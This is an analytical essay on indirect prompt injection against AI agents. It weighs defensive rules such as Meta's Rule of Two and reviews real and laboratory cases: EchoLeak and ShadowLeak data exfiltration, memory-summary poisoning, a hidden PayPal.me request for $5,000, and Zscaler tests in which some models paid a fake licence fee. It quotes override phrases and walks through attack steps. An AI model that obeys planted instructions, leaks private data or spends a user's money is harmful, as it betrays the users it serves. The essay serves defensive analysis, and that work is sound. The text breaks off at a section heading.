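
Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover harmful actions. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in a session, which starts with a fresh context:

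- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" includes deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check must approve the agent's actions. A payment account is a sensitive system, so an agent that reads web pages and pays from such an account has all three. Under the rule, the PayPal.me payment would need approval.

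Meta gives examples of how to stay within the rule. A travel assistant searches the web and has the user's private details, so the user confirms every booking and deposit. A research assistant can visit any site and fill in forms, but its browser has no saved logins. A coding agent with access to a company's live systems reads only material that has passed a filter based on its author. An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

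In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because it covers more than data theft. But Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", and Willison soon added that this was wrong. An agent with no access to private data or systems could, for example, send spam through forms on other people's websites. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences and as a supplement to least privilege. It also warns that a user may approve an action blindly.

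OpenAI uses a test with only two conditions. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). The test catches the combination of A and C, but it also flags almost any agent that reads outside content and acts.

A rule that applies to one session at a time can fail if the agent keeps memory between sessions. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, describes planted instructions that an agent saves to memory and reloads in every later session. An agent might read a hostile web page on Monday, when it can't act, and follow the saved instruction on Tuesday, when it can act but reads no web pages. Both sessions appear to satisfy the Rule of Two unless the developer counts the agent's memory as an untrustworthy input.

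None of these tests accounts for how much an agent can spend. Under the Rule of Two, an agent with a $50 limit has the same properties as one with an unlimited account, although the second agent's worst case in the example is at least 100 times larger. OpenAI's comparison of an agent to a customer-support worker handles this better. The worker's employer expects customers to sometimes mislead the worker, so its software limits the refunds the worker can give.

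### The case for wording and resistance

A planted instruction does harm only if the model follows it. If models almost never did, an agent's powers would matter much less, and recent results make this a serious objection. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in auto mode, where software, not the user, decides whether to allow an action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

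If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. But the testers ran each scenario ten times. If those ten runs tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 observations, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. In the illustrative example, even a 0.4% rate would mean 40 completed payments and a loss of $200,000 for the agents without a limit.

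A fixed set of attacks also can't represent attacks people haven't written yet. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported new attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of five runs. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the true risk wasn't zero. Willison would still rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

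The choice of model affects the expected loss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the three Claude models, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable ones. Across all the models, though, the correlation between scores on a science test and attack success was only −0.31, which could easily arise by chance.

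Greater ability can also increase the harm. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents and found that they began to follow planted instructions 16% to 86% of the time but achieved the attacker's goal only 0% to 17% of the time. The agents often lacked the skill to complete the attack, which a later version of *WASP* calls "security by incompetence". In the formula, p was high and q was low. If q rose from 20% to 90% as models improved, p would have to fall from 1% to about 0.2% to keep the expected loss the same. In Trajectory Labs' test, the Claude models resisted well enough that their greater competence did no harm, but Rehberger's results show that this doesn't hold for every attack.

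### How much of the claim holds

An agent with broader powers can have a lower expected loss if its model is resistant enough to injection. Suppose the agents without a spending limit followed the $5,000 request only 0.001% of the time. Over 10,000 readings, they would lose $500 on average, while the agents with a $50 limit and a 1% chance of obeying could lose $5,000.

An agent's powers determine the most harm a planted instruction can do, provided that the developer counts everything the agent can reach and enforces the limits outside the model. The attacker's wording and the model's resistance determine how often an attack succeeds within those limits. If two agents obey planted instructions equally often, the one with greater powers can do more harm. When an agent needs a large payment limit to do its job, the model's resistance matters as much as the agent's powers, because the developer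 can't lower the limit further.

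## Why read-only agents are low risk, and when they are not

Many agents don't need a payment limit because they don't need to make payments. If an agent that only reads pages and writes answers follows a planted instruction to send $5,000, no software carries out the request, and at worst the agent falsely tells the user that it has paid. Instructions to delete files or email a stranger fail in the same way.

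An attacker can still change a read-only agent's answer. Steve Wilson, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, lists the effects on a system that only produces summaries as "false information, omitted facts, or manipulated decisions". Of the ten planted instructions that Sewani found on live websites, five were meant only to change the answer. One was to write a poem about corn instead of discussing the page, and another was to credit the site's author and keep repeating the word "cows". The other five, which included instructions to make a payment, make a donation and delete files, needed a tool or a way to send data out.

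Sewani's low-risk rating for summarisers therefore holds only if someone catches a wrong answer before it does damage, reading doesn't send anything out, and nothing the agent reads can outlast the session. For each condition, researchers have published cases in which it was not met.

### When someone acts on the answer

People use agents partly to avoid checking things themselves, so a wrong answer can lead directly to a wrong decision. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes a website that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Text hidden from human visitors claimed that the site was DeBank's authoritative address and should rank first in searches, including searches about whether DeBank is safe. The site's metadata falsely named DeBank's real domain as the publisher.

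Zscaler, a security company, gave an agent the text of web pages and asked it which addresses were trusted for DeBank. It removed the agent's payment tool, since the site didn't ask for money, and ran the test with 26 models in three scenarios:

| Pages supplied to the agent | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| Fake site, with the official DeBank site for reference | None |
| Fake site and other web sources, without the official site | GPT-5.4 |
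| Fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Zscaler concludes that a known-good reference improves the results, but doesn't explain why. It probably helps because the model can compare the official site with the fake one, including their addresses. When the fake site is the only page, everything in the context about DeBank comes from the attacker, and the model can check it only against its training. Having other sources doesn't guarantee that a model will reject the fake site, since GPT-5.4 accepted it even when it had them.

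The evidence for this is thin, because one failure among 26 models is hard to distinguish from none. Zscaler also doesn't report a run with the hidden text removed, so the two models may have been misled by the ordinary imitation rather than the planted instruction. A reference also helps only if someone already knows the right address, which is realistic for a company that keeps a list of its banks and suppliers but less so for a user who asks the agent because they don't know it.

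The agent in this test had no control over anyone's cryptocurrency, but a user who believed its answer could have logged in to the fake site. Zscaler also warns that the error can spread if software stores the agent's answer where other systems later retrieve it.

Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, measured the effect of indirect prompt injection on an email summariser that had no tools. In this laboratory test at Forcepoint, which used only invented data, a Microsoft Outlook add-in sent an email's headers and body to a program that merged them into one prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. The add-in then displayed the model's summary.

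Gibney used two versions of one email. They looked the same in Outlook except for some extra blank space, but the second also contained invisible text, with false details and an instruction to the summariser not to mention the notice. This hidden text made up 472 of the 1,009 characters that reached the model. Gibney set the success criteria in advance and ran each version ten times.

All ten summaries of the clean email gave the real contact and deadline. The ten summaries of the altered email gave neither, and all of them stated a false date and an amount of €46,200, more than five times the real invoice. None mentioned the hidden notice, so a reader had no reason to suspect anything.

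The ten repetitions add little to the result, because Gibney set the temperature to 0, which makes the runs nearly identical. The test covered one email and one model, and Gibney deliberately built the summariser without safeguards. As Gibney notes, the test also can't separate the effect of the invisible text from the effect of the instruction. A model that reads two different amounts might report the wrong one without following the planted instruction. In that case, training models to resist such instructions wouldn't fully solve the problem. Gibney's first recommendation, to give the model only the text that the user can see, would help either way.

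A clerk who paid the amount in the false summary would overpay by more than €36,000, even though the summariser couldn't pay anyone. In the formula for expected loss, q becomes the chance that the clerk acts on the summary, and D depends on how much the clerk is authorised to spend.

An attacker can also use a read-only agent's answer to get new permissions. Cato Networks (2026) demonstrated this with the page summariser in BrowserOS, a browser with a built-in agent. Hidden text in an article led the agent to include a persuasive recommendation and a link in its summary. A user who clicked the link reached an authorisation page that looked legitimate, where they could grant the attacker account access that the summariser never had.

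If a program acts on the agent's answer, there may be no person to notice that the answer looks odd. In the Grok wallet theft, for instance, another program executed a text reply from xAI's chatbot Grok.

### When reading sends data out

An agent that fetches a web page sends the page's address to the site. An attacker can plant an instruction to fetch an address with private information added to it, and then read that information in the site's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that this can happen in the background, when software loads an image or previews a link. The agent's written answer may contain nothing suspicious.

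EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed, worked this way. Copilot is an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. It couldn't send emails on its own, but Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how researchers at the company Aim Security got data out of it anyway:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains a planted instruction.
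2. The employee later asks Copilot about something, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instruction and puts private data into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The program that displays the answer loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the employee only had to ask Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, without opening the email or clicking on anything. An attacker could therefore choose a common subject, such as how to take leave.

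Microsoft already had safeguards against several of these steps. A classifier looked for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links, and the display could load images only from approved domains. The attack got past all of them. It got around the domain restriction by using an approved Microsoft service that would forward the request. Similarly, OpenAI says it doesn't rely on lists of trusted sites because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

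Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately in early 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. It knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

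A developer who listed Copilot's tools would have missed this outward channel, because it was in the program that displayed the answers. The same agent can therefore be safer in one program than in another. PromptArmor points out that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram preview links, and that a preview makes the same type of request as a click. An agent that answers through such an app can leak data as soon as its message appears.

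The request can also come from the AI company's servers. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent a crafted email to an inbox connected to ChatGPT's deep research agent. The agent then visited the attacker's web address, sending data from the inbox in the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that this traffic might not appear in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its own computers. The researchers reported that the attack worked in all of their repeated controlled tests.

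AI companies have responded by restricting which addresses an agent can fetch. OpenAI's agents can automatically load only addresses that a separate crawler has already found on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address that contains a user's secret is unlikely to be on its list. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. This protects against leaks through the address, but a page at an allowed address can still contain a planted instruction.

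Similarly, Anthropic's chat assistant, Claude, can fetch an address only if the user typed it or the search tool returned it. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in this design that could expose Claude's memories of a user's past conversations. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, warns that data could be stolen when Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. It advises using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

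Telling the model to keep data private is weaker protection than restricting addresses. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models invented user profiles and an ordinary task that ended in a tool call. In most sessions, an untrusted memo also contained a request for personal details in the call, often with a claim that they were required. The models included at least one unauthorised detail, such as the user's age or income, in 60 of 120 sessions. They did so in 20 of 30 sessions with no privacy rule in the prompt and in 8 of 30 with the strictest rule.

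Dong and colleagues captured the proposed calls on their own machine, so no data reached an outsider. Ordinary software could have inspected each call's details at that point and blocked the leaks. A developer who checks only which tool the agent is using would have allowed the calls, because they were otherwise valid.

### Whether visiting agents make the request

These cases show what an agent can do in a demonstration. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) reports what happened on an ordinary website, a personal site where the software researcher Martin Monperrus planted harmless instructions for 11 days in April 2026. Each page contained, in tiny white text, one of three randomly chosen instructions for visiting agents to request a particular address on the same site. The request was to include the agent's name and a code identifying the instruction.

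After removing test traffic, Monperrus logged 48 requests. The code appeared in 11 of them according to one table and 10 according to another, but never with a real name. OpenAI's crawler GPTBot sent the code but left the name empty or sent the unfilled placeholder. One request from the crawler of Baidu, the Chinese search company, gave the name "claude" but not the code.

Crawlers collect addresses wherever they find them, so GPTBot could have sent its requests after copying the address from the page, although Monperrus interprets them as obedience. At least one crawler, Bytespider, seems to have copied the address, since some of its requests included stray punctuation from the surrounding text. Filling in the name is better evidence of obedience because the visitor has to interpret the instruction. It is also closer to data theft, in which an agent must add information it has to the address.

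The experiment shows that planted text can lead automated visitors to make a request, but not that any of them correctly added information of their own. We also can't calculate a success rate for agents from it, because many of the visitors were crawlers with no user and no private data, and nobody knows how many agents read the pages. The experiment ended early because someone reported the hidden text to the hosting company as a policy violation.

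Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test with a better way to identify visitors. The testers made twelve copies of a product page for earbuds, each at a secret address, and gave each of twelve consumer assistants a different one. They could therefore trace any request for a page to a single assistant. They asked each assistant what a buyer should know about the earbuds. One assistant obeyed the instruction hidden in the page, and three warned the user about it. Twelve assistants are too few to give a reliable rate, but they ran with real users' default settings, unlike most agents in laboratory tests.

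### When memory outlasts the session

An agent with memory can reload a planted instruction in a later session, as McKerchar's guide describes. In *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), Unit 42 demonstrates such an attack on a travel assistant it built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. The assistant could read websites and book, look up and cancel trips. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and the software stored the summary and added it to the assistant's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

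In the demonstration, the user asked the assistant to read a web page about national parks that contained a planted instruction. The assistant answered normally. The attacker had written the instruction for the summarising step, where the model copied it into the summary. Several days later, the user came back to book a trip. The assistant made the booking and also used its tool for reading websites to send the details to the attacker's server. Nothing in the conversation revealed this to the user.

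Saving the instruction to memory also gave it more authority. In Zhao and colleagues' notation, it first entered the context as outside content and returned in the next session among the developer's rules. A gate that judges an action by the source of each passage would then treat the attacker's text as trusted, unless the software also recorded where the memory came from.

The assistant had the same tools in both sessions, so Unit 42 didn't show an instruction passing from a weaker agent to a stronger one. But the stored summary would have carried the instruction into the second session even if a developer had added a payment tool in between.

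Unit 42 gave no success rate and did not turn on Bedrock's Guardrails, which can filter out prompt attacks. Amazon replied that developers can easily reduce the risk by turning on the platform's protections, and Unit 42 agrees that these would stop this attack. Each user also had a separate memory, so one poisoned page affected only the person who asked the assistant to read it. If many users shared a memory, the page could affect the others too.

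### A definition that developers can check

In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, the read-only label covers only whether a tool modifies its environment. A separate label covers whether the tool interacts with outside parties (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). A tool that fetches web pages can therefore be correctly labelled read-only and still provide a way to send data out. Software may also skip the confirmation step for a read-only tool from a trusted source, which removes a chance to stop a leak.

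The labels are also only hints. Whoever supplies a tool can label it falsely, and a tool's label can't show what the tool makes possible when combined with others. The blog recommends network controls or an isolated environment for anyone who needs a guarantee that data can't leave.

A stricter definition is that an agent is read-only if it meets three conditions:

- **No outward channel.** Neither the agent nor the program that displays its answers can send a request to a third party. To check this, a developer can block outgoing traffic at the network level and confirm that test answers containing links and images trigger no requests. The test has to include any servers that fetch pages for the agent.
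- **No lasting memory.** Nothing from one session reaches another, whether through saved summaries, files or a shared database. A developer can check where the agent's software writes data and whether any later session reads it.
- **No automatic use of the output.** Answers go only to a person, and no program executes them or uses them to make a decision. A developer can check this by tracing every system that receives the answers.

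Under this definition, an ordinary browser summariser isn't read-only, because it has to contact websites. It could meet the first condition if it worked from stored copies of pages. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode does something similar. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode uses only cached content, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off deep research and agent mode and may stop ChatGPT from displaying images.

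Lockdown Mode still falls short of the strict definition. It doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, and in company-managed workspaces it doesn't automatically turn off connected apps. OpenAI therefore doesn't guarantee that data can't leave. The restrictions also make ChatGPT less useful, since search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI recommends the setting mainly for people and organisations that handle sensitive data.

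Even an agent that meets all three conditions can give a wrong answer. Gibney's summariser had no tools and showed its output only to a person, but it still reported the false amount every time. A clerk would need to check the invoice itself before paying.

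## The PayPal.me instruction that Unit 42 found on live websites

An agent with its own payment account can send money without anyone checking an invoice. Unit 42's report of 3 March 2026 described twelve planted instructions from live websites, and the seventh, headed "Free Money", was aimed at agents that can pay. Two related sites contained hidden instructions to open a PayPal.me link, send $5,000 and confirm the payment. A PayPal.me link opens a genuine PayPal page for paying one particular account, and Unit 42 writes that the attackers controlled the account in this case.

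Unit 42 rated the case "high" on a scale with four levels:

- low, for pranks, nonsense output and attempts to keep bots away
- medium, for attempts to bias a judgement, such as a hiring decision
- high, for attempts to make money or to get a scam past an automated check
- critical, for attempts to destroy data, leak sensitive information or crash a system

Because the scale grades only what the attacker wanted, an instruction to buy a $45 pair of running shoes also got a "high".

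### The owner and purpose of the sites

Neither Unit 42 nor Sewani, who reported one of the two sites again in April, says who owns the sites or what they are for. Nothing else about the sites appears to be public.

The two sites have similar names, and the PayPal.me account has the same name as one of them, so whoever runs that site probably planted the text. A hacker who had broken into someone else's site would be unlikely to have a matching account. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched half of a monthly archive of the public web and likewise traced 81% of the planted instructions to the site's own operator. Most of the rest came from people who post on other people's platforms, for example in job adverts.

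The purpose is harder to infer. The writer may have been a thief, but could also have been a joker, a researcher testing whether any agent would obey, or a site owner annoyed by AI crawlers. Knowing whether the account ever received $5,000 from a stranger would help, but neither report covers that.

### How others reported the case

Sewani interprets the text much more confidently. It gives an exact link, an exact amount and the steps to follow on the page, and Sewani concludes that it is "not a probe, but a weaponized payload intended for immediate execution". But a joke or an experiment could be just as specific, because an instruction to pay needs an amount and a recipient. Sewani also thinks the attacker chose PayPal because a model might check whether an address looks trustworthy before acting. That is possible, but PayPal.me is also an easy way for anyone to ask for money.

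The amount is some evidence that the instruction wasn't a serious attempt at theft. A thief would do better to ask for a sum small enough to fit under a typical spending limit and avoid attention.

Google and Sewani's employer, Forcepoint, published separate reports on planted instructions in the same week of April, and some later accounts mixed them up. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered both and correctly credited the PayPal case to Forcepoint. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* also credited Forcepoint, but called all ten of Forcepoint's examples new, although Unit 42 had published this one about seven weeks earlier. Enterprise DNA, a training company, credited the PayPal instructions to Google's researchers.

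Google's report doesn't mention PayPal or payments. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, Google found two types of malicious instructions, data theft and destruction. AI News (2026) made a different mistake, reporting that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". Google found instructions on pages but did not report that any agent had followed them.

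Two security companies reported the same planted text, and neither reported a theft. These errors could lead someone who read all the coverage to think that three organisations had each found attackers stealing through PayPal.

### What must happen before the money moves

For the $5,000 to reach the attacker, six things have to be true:

1. An agent visits one of the pages.
2. The hidden text survives when the agent's software converts the page for the model.
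3. The model obeys the text.
4. The agent can use a signed-in PayPal account with enough money.
5. No confirmation step stops the payment.
6. The payment passes PayPal's own checks.

In the formula for expected loss, the visit and the conversion determine N, the number of times an agent reads the instruction. The model's obedience corresponds to p, and the last three conditions together correspond to q. The published evidence shows that the text was on these two sites for an agent to read. All six conditions depend on that, but it doesn't establish that any of them was met.

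Neither report gives the number of agents that visited. Many of the automated visitors in Monperrus's experiment were crawlers, which have no access to a user's money. An agent with a payment account would probably visit these sites only if its user's task led it there, and it isn't clear what task would.

Agents rarely give a model the page as a person sees it. Often their software removes the page's code and keeps only the text, so whether the model receives the instruction can depend on where the author hid it. The two reports differ on where that was. Unit 42 classifies the hiding method as "CSS rendering suppression", meaning the page's styling stops the browser from displaying the text. Sewani found the text in an HTML comment, a note in the page's source code that browsers don't display.

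The difference could decide whether the attack works. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions hidden in different ways, then sent agents to read it. The instructions in an HTML comment and an image's alternative text never reached a model. The other four did, including one hidden with styling. The software that extracted the text ignored the styling, so it included the words that the page didn't display.

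Sewani is probably right about the comment. Unit 42 describes its screenshot of the PayPal instruction as a "green text comment", and it gave the same styling label to another instruction, which appears inside comment tags in its screenshot. If the PayPal instruction was also in a comment, the request for $5,000 would have reached an agent that gives its model the page's full source code, but not an agent with software like Saxton's.

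Neither Unit 42 nor Sewani reports testing the PayPal.me instruction on a model. The closest evidence comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who took 100 different instructions from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and checked each answer by hand.

| Format of the page | Runs in which the model obeyed |
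|---|---|
| Plain text, with the code removed | 3.9% |
| HTML source code | 1.1% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% |
| Full server response, including technical headers | 0.2% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the signs that someone hid the instruction. A model that reads the source code can see that a sentence sits in an invisible element. But the rates for the longer formats were low partly because some runs failed. About a fifth of the runs on source code and a quarter of those on full responses ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

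Small models followed the planted instruction 8% of the time on plain text, while the other groups followed it 2.4% to 3.4% of the time. In six runs, the model identified the instruction as an attack and followed it anyway.

These rates are for summaries, and a model that follows a stranger's instruction to change its writing style might still refuse to send that stranger money. In Saxton's test, all three agents that read the page reported the hidden instructions as untrusted text and didn't follow them, even though one had a command line and an email tool. The test used one page on one person's home system, so it can't show how often such an instruction would work.

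Sewani lists the kinds of agent that could pay, such as a browser agent with saved payment details, but doesn't estimate how many people use one. The planted text includes an instruction to confirm the purchase. That could get an agent to press the confirmation button on PayPal's page, but if the agent's own software requires the user's approval, pressing the button doesn't provide it. Neither report discusses whether PayPal would question a $5,000 payment to an unfamiliar account.

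Some invented numbers show how the conditions combine. Suppose half of the visiting agents receive the text, 1% of those obey it, and a tenth of the obedient ones have a funded account. Suppose also that half of those have no confirmation step, and that PayPal lets half of the remaining payments through. The chance that a visit ends in a payment is then

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. Each factor has to be the rate among agents that passed the earlier steps.

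A one-in-8,000 chance is nearly safe for a single user, but it is worth an average of about 63 cents per visit to the attacker, and the sentence costs almost nothing to publish. The attack can therefore still be worthwhile if enough agents read the page, even though it depends on a long chain of conditions.

### Unit 42's other payment cases

Three more of Unit 42's twelve cases involve payments, and it rated all of them "high".

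| What the text asked the agent to do | Where the text was |
|---|---|
| Subscribe the user to a paid "pro plan", starting with a Google login | In a script that the page loads |
| Donate through a link to the payment company Stripe | In the page's metadata |
| Buy running shoes for $45 | Positioned off the edge of the screen |

None of the three is clearly theft. The subscription text appears in a description of a plan with limits on text requests and features for programmers, so it may be an aggressive sales pitch to potential customers' agents. The donation request is on a site that offers 3D models, and the owner may just want donations. Sewani's list includes a similar request in the metadata of a different site. Any of these would still be harmful if an agent spent a user's money without permission, though the user might get a subscription or a pair of shoes in return.

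The hidden text on the shoe page presented the purchase as part of a test that the agent would fail unless it acted immediately. This could be a pressure tactic, or the page could be a real test.

The PayPal.me text is the simplest of the four and the only one that offers nothing in return. In July, Zscaler reported a later campaign that planted text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

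The most common aims of the prompt injections Unit 42 found were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unauthorised payments weren't among these three, so they made up at most 9.5%.

Visible text was the most common category in Unit 42's figures on hiding methods, at 37.8% of cases. Text placed in HTML attributes made up 19.8% (18.6% in the accompanying chart), and styling that suppresses display made up 16.9%. Khodayari and colleagues, by contrast, classified about 87% of the instructions they found as invisible to people. About half of all their cases were in the headers that a server sends before the page, which visitors don't see. The two samples also came from different places, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the whole web.

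### Forcepoint's search and Google's sweep

Forcepoint, Google and Khodayari's team all began by searching for phrases typical of planted instructions. Sewani lists four that led to Forcepoint's ten cases, including "ignore previous instructions" and "If you are an LLM". Such a search misses planted instructions with unusual wording and finds many pages that only discuss the attack.

Sewani points out that security researchers explain prompt injection with the same phrases attackers use to carry it out. A search for those phrases would also flag Unit 42's report, which quotes planted instructions and opens with a directive asking AI agents not to follow them. A person or a program has to judge from context whether a phrase is an example or a command, which Sewani writes is hard to do at scale.

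*AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, describes how Google searched for known phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often from research papers and educational posts. Google had its Gemini model judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and people then reviewed the results.

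Khodayari and colleagues, who also used Common Crawl, report the numbers that Google leaves out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 (43%) were real instructions to AI systems. They appeared on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, and those pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. The team calls these counts a lower bound because the search would miss disguised or non-English instructions, text inside images, and pages that show the instruction only to AI visitors.

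Google sorted the prompt injections it found into harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and malicious instructions. One prank asked the agent to tweet like a bird. Some site owners tried to waste a crawler's time by sending it to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were simple, and Google's example came from a website author running an experiment. Google also found a command to delete all of a user's files, which it thought was unlikely to succeed.

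Khodayari and colleagues also searched two other services that index internet-connected machines, which brought their total to 15,387 instructions. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them output garbage. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and payment isn't among the objectives the researchers identified. Some of the 2,632 instructions whose purpose they couldn't determine could be payment requests, but such requests appear to be rare on the public web.

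Google reported a 32% rise in its malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the most widely repeated number from its report, but it is difficult to interpret without the counts. The rise could be chance if it was from 50 cases to 66, but not if it was from 5,000 to 6,600. Google also doesn't say whether the number of cases rose by 32% or their share of all pages did. Snapshots vary between two and three billion pages, so the number of cases could rise by a third just because the later snapshot was larger.

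If Google counted pages, a single website could also have a large effect on the total. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one instruction, to tell a story about some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages on just two hosts. One person could make the total jump by adding a malicious line to every page of such a site. Google's conclusion that interest in these attacks is growing is plausible, but this number is weak evidence for it.

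### "Actively weaponized" or "experiments or pranks"

Unit 42 says in its summary that indirect prompt injection is "being actively weaponized". Google mostly found individual website authors who "seemed to be running experiments or pranks". Both descriptions could be accurate, because Google described the typical case and Unit 42 highlighted the worst ones.

Unit 42's best evidence that these attacks have been "weaponized" comes from a different case than the PayPal.me instruction. In December 2025 it reported a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI system approve the advert, with the same demand hidden and disguised in many different ways. Someone had put considerable effort into helping a real scam, so the word is fair here. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such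 an attack worked on an ad-checking system in use.

Unit 42's twelve cases range down to a blog post with a hidden request to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The report's conclusion is also more cautious than its summary, describing attackers as "already experimenting" with different techniques.

Forcepoint's ten cases are similarly mixed, and Infosecurity Magazine calls several of them fairly innocuous. Sewani tends to choose the more sinister explanation. One page contained a request for a secret API key, a credential that lets software use a paid service, along with an instruction not to "spit out the flag". Sewani interprets the second part as an attempt to hide the attack, but players in hacking competitions have to find a secret string called a "flag", so the page may have been a puzzle. Another instruction, which Sewani considers the most technically sophisticated of the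 ten, was labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label was meant to mislead anyone who inspected the code, but the instruction may have been a joke.

Sewani also argues that similar wording on several sites suggests "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of instances, but write that their data doesn't show coordination. People copying a famous phrase like "Ignore all previous instructions" from each other would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

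Two of the three companies sell protection against these attacks, so they benefit if readers are worried. Unit 42's report lists four Palo Alto Networks products near the top, and Forcepoint's ends with a notice that its software blocks the sites. Google has the opposite interest, because it sells AI models and agents that people are less likely to buy if they think these attacks are common. It still expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, as agents become more useful to hijack and attackers automate their work.

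Khodayari and colleagues conclude that planted instructions are "not yet a dominant threat" but are common and persistent enough to deserve attention. About two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction then. An instruction can therefore stay on a page long enough for a more obedient or more powerful agent to read it.

The PayPal.me text could belong in either group. It is a request for money that offers nothing in return, as a thief's would be, but it is plain and shows none of the effort that went into the military-glasses page. If an agent obeyed it, $5,000 would leave the user's account whatever the author intended, though an author who meant it as a joke might return the money.

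## Agents that can pay: tests, thefts and spending limits

Neither Unit 42 nor Sewani reports testing the PayPal.me text on an agent that could pay. In July 2026, Zscaler ran such a test with a different fraudulent website. The site posed as documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code, and its creator had filled it with keywords so that it would appear in searches about installation errors. In the site's metadata and in a hidden passage, the creator claimed that developers needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. The site sold the key through a Stripe link or for about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and generated a fake key after a payment in ether.

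Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments. It told the agent to help developers with coding problems and to choose which tools to use. The agent ran in a sandbox with no real money. Zscaler tested it with 26 models, and four paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision.

This is a count of models, not an attack success rate. Zscaler doesn't report how often it ran each model, so a model that pays in a fifth of runs could have ended up in either group. Google has since released Gemini 4, which did well in PromptArmor's comparison.

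As with the fake DeBank site, Zscaler doesn't report a run without the hidden text. The visible page offers human developers the same ways to pay for the same worthless key, so the four models may have been misled by the visible offer alone. If so, software that removes hidden text wouldn't have protected them.

Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit, to measure the most an attacker could exploit. But the page asked for only $3, so an agent with a $10 limit could have paid too.

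### Whether any agent paid the real site

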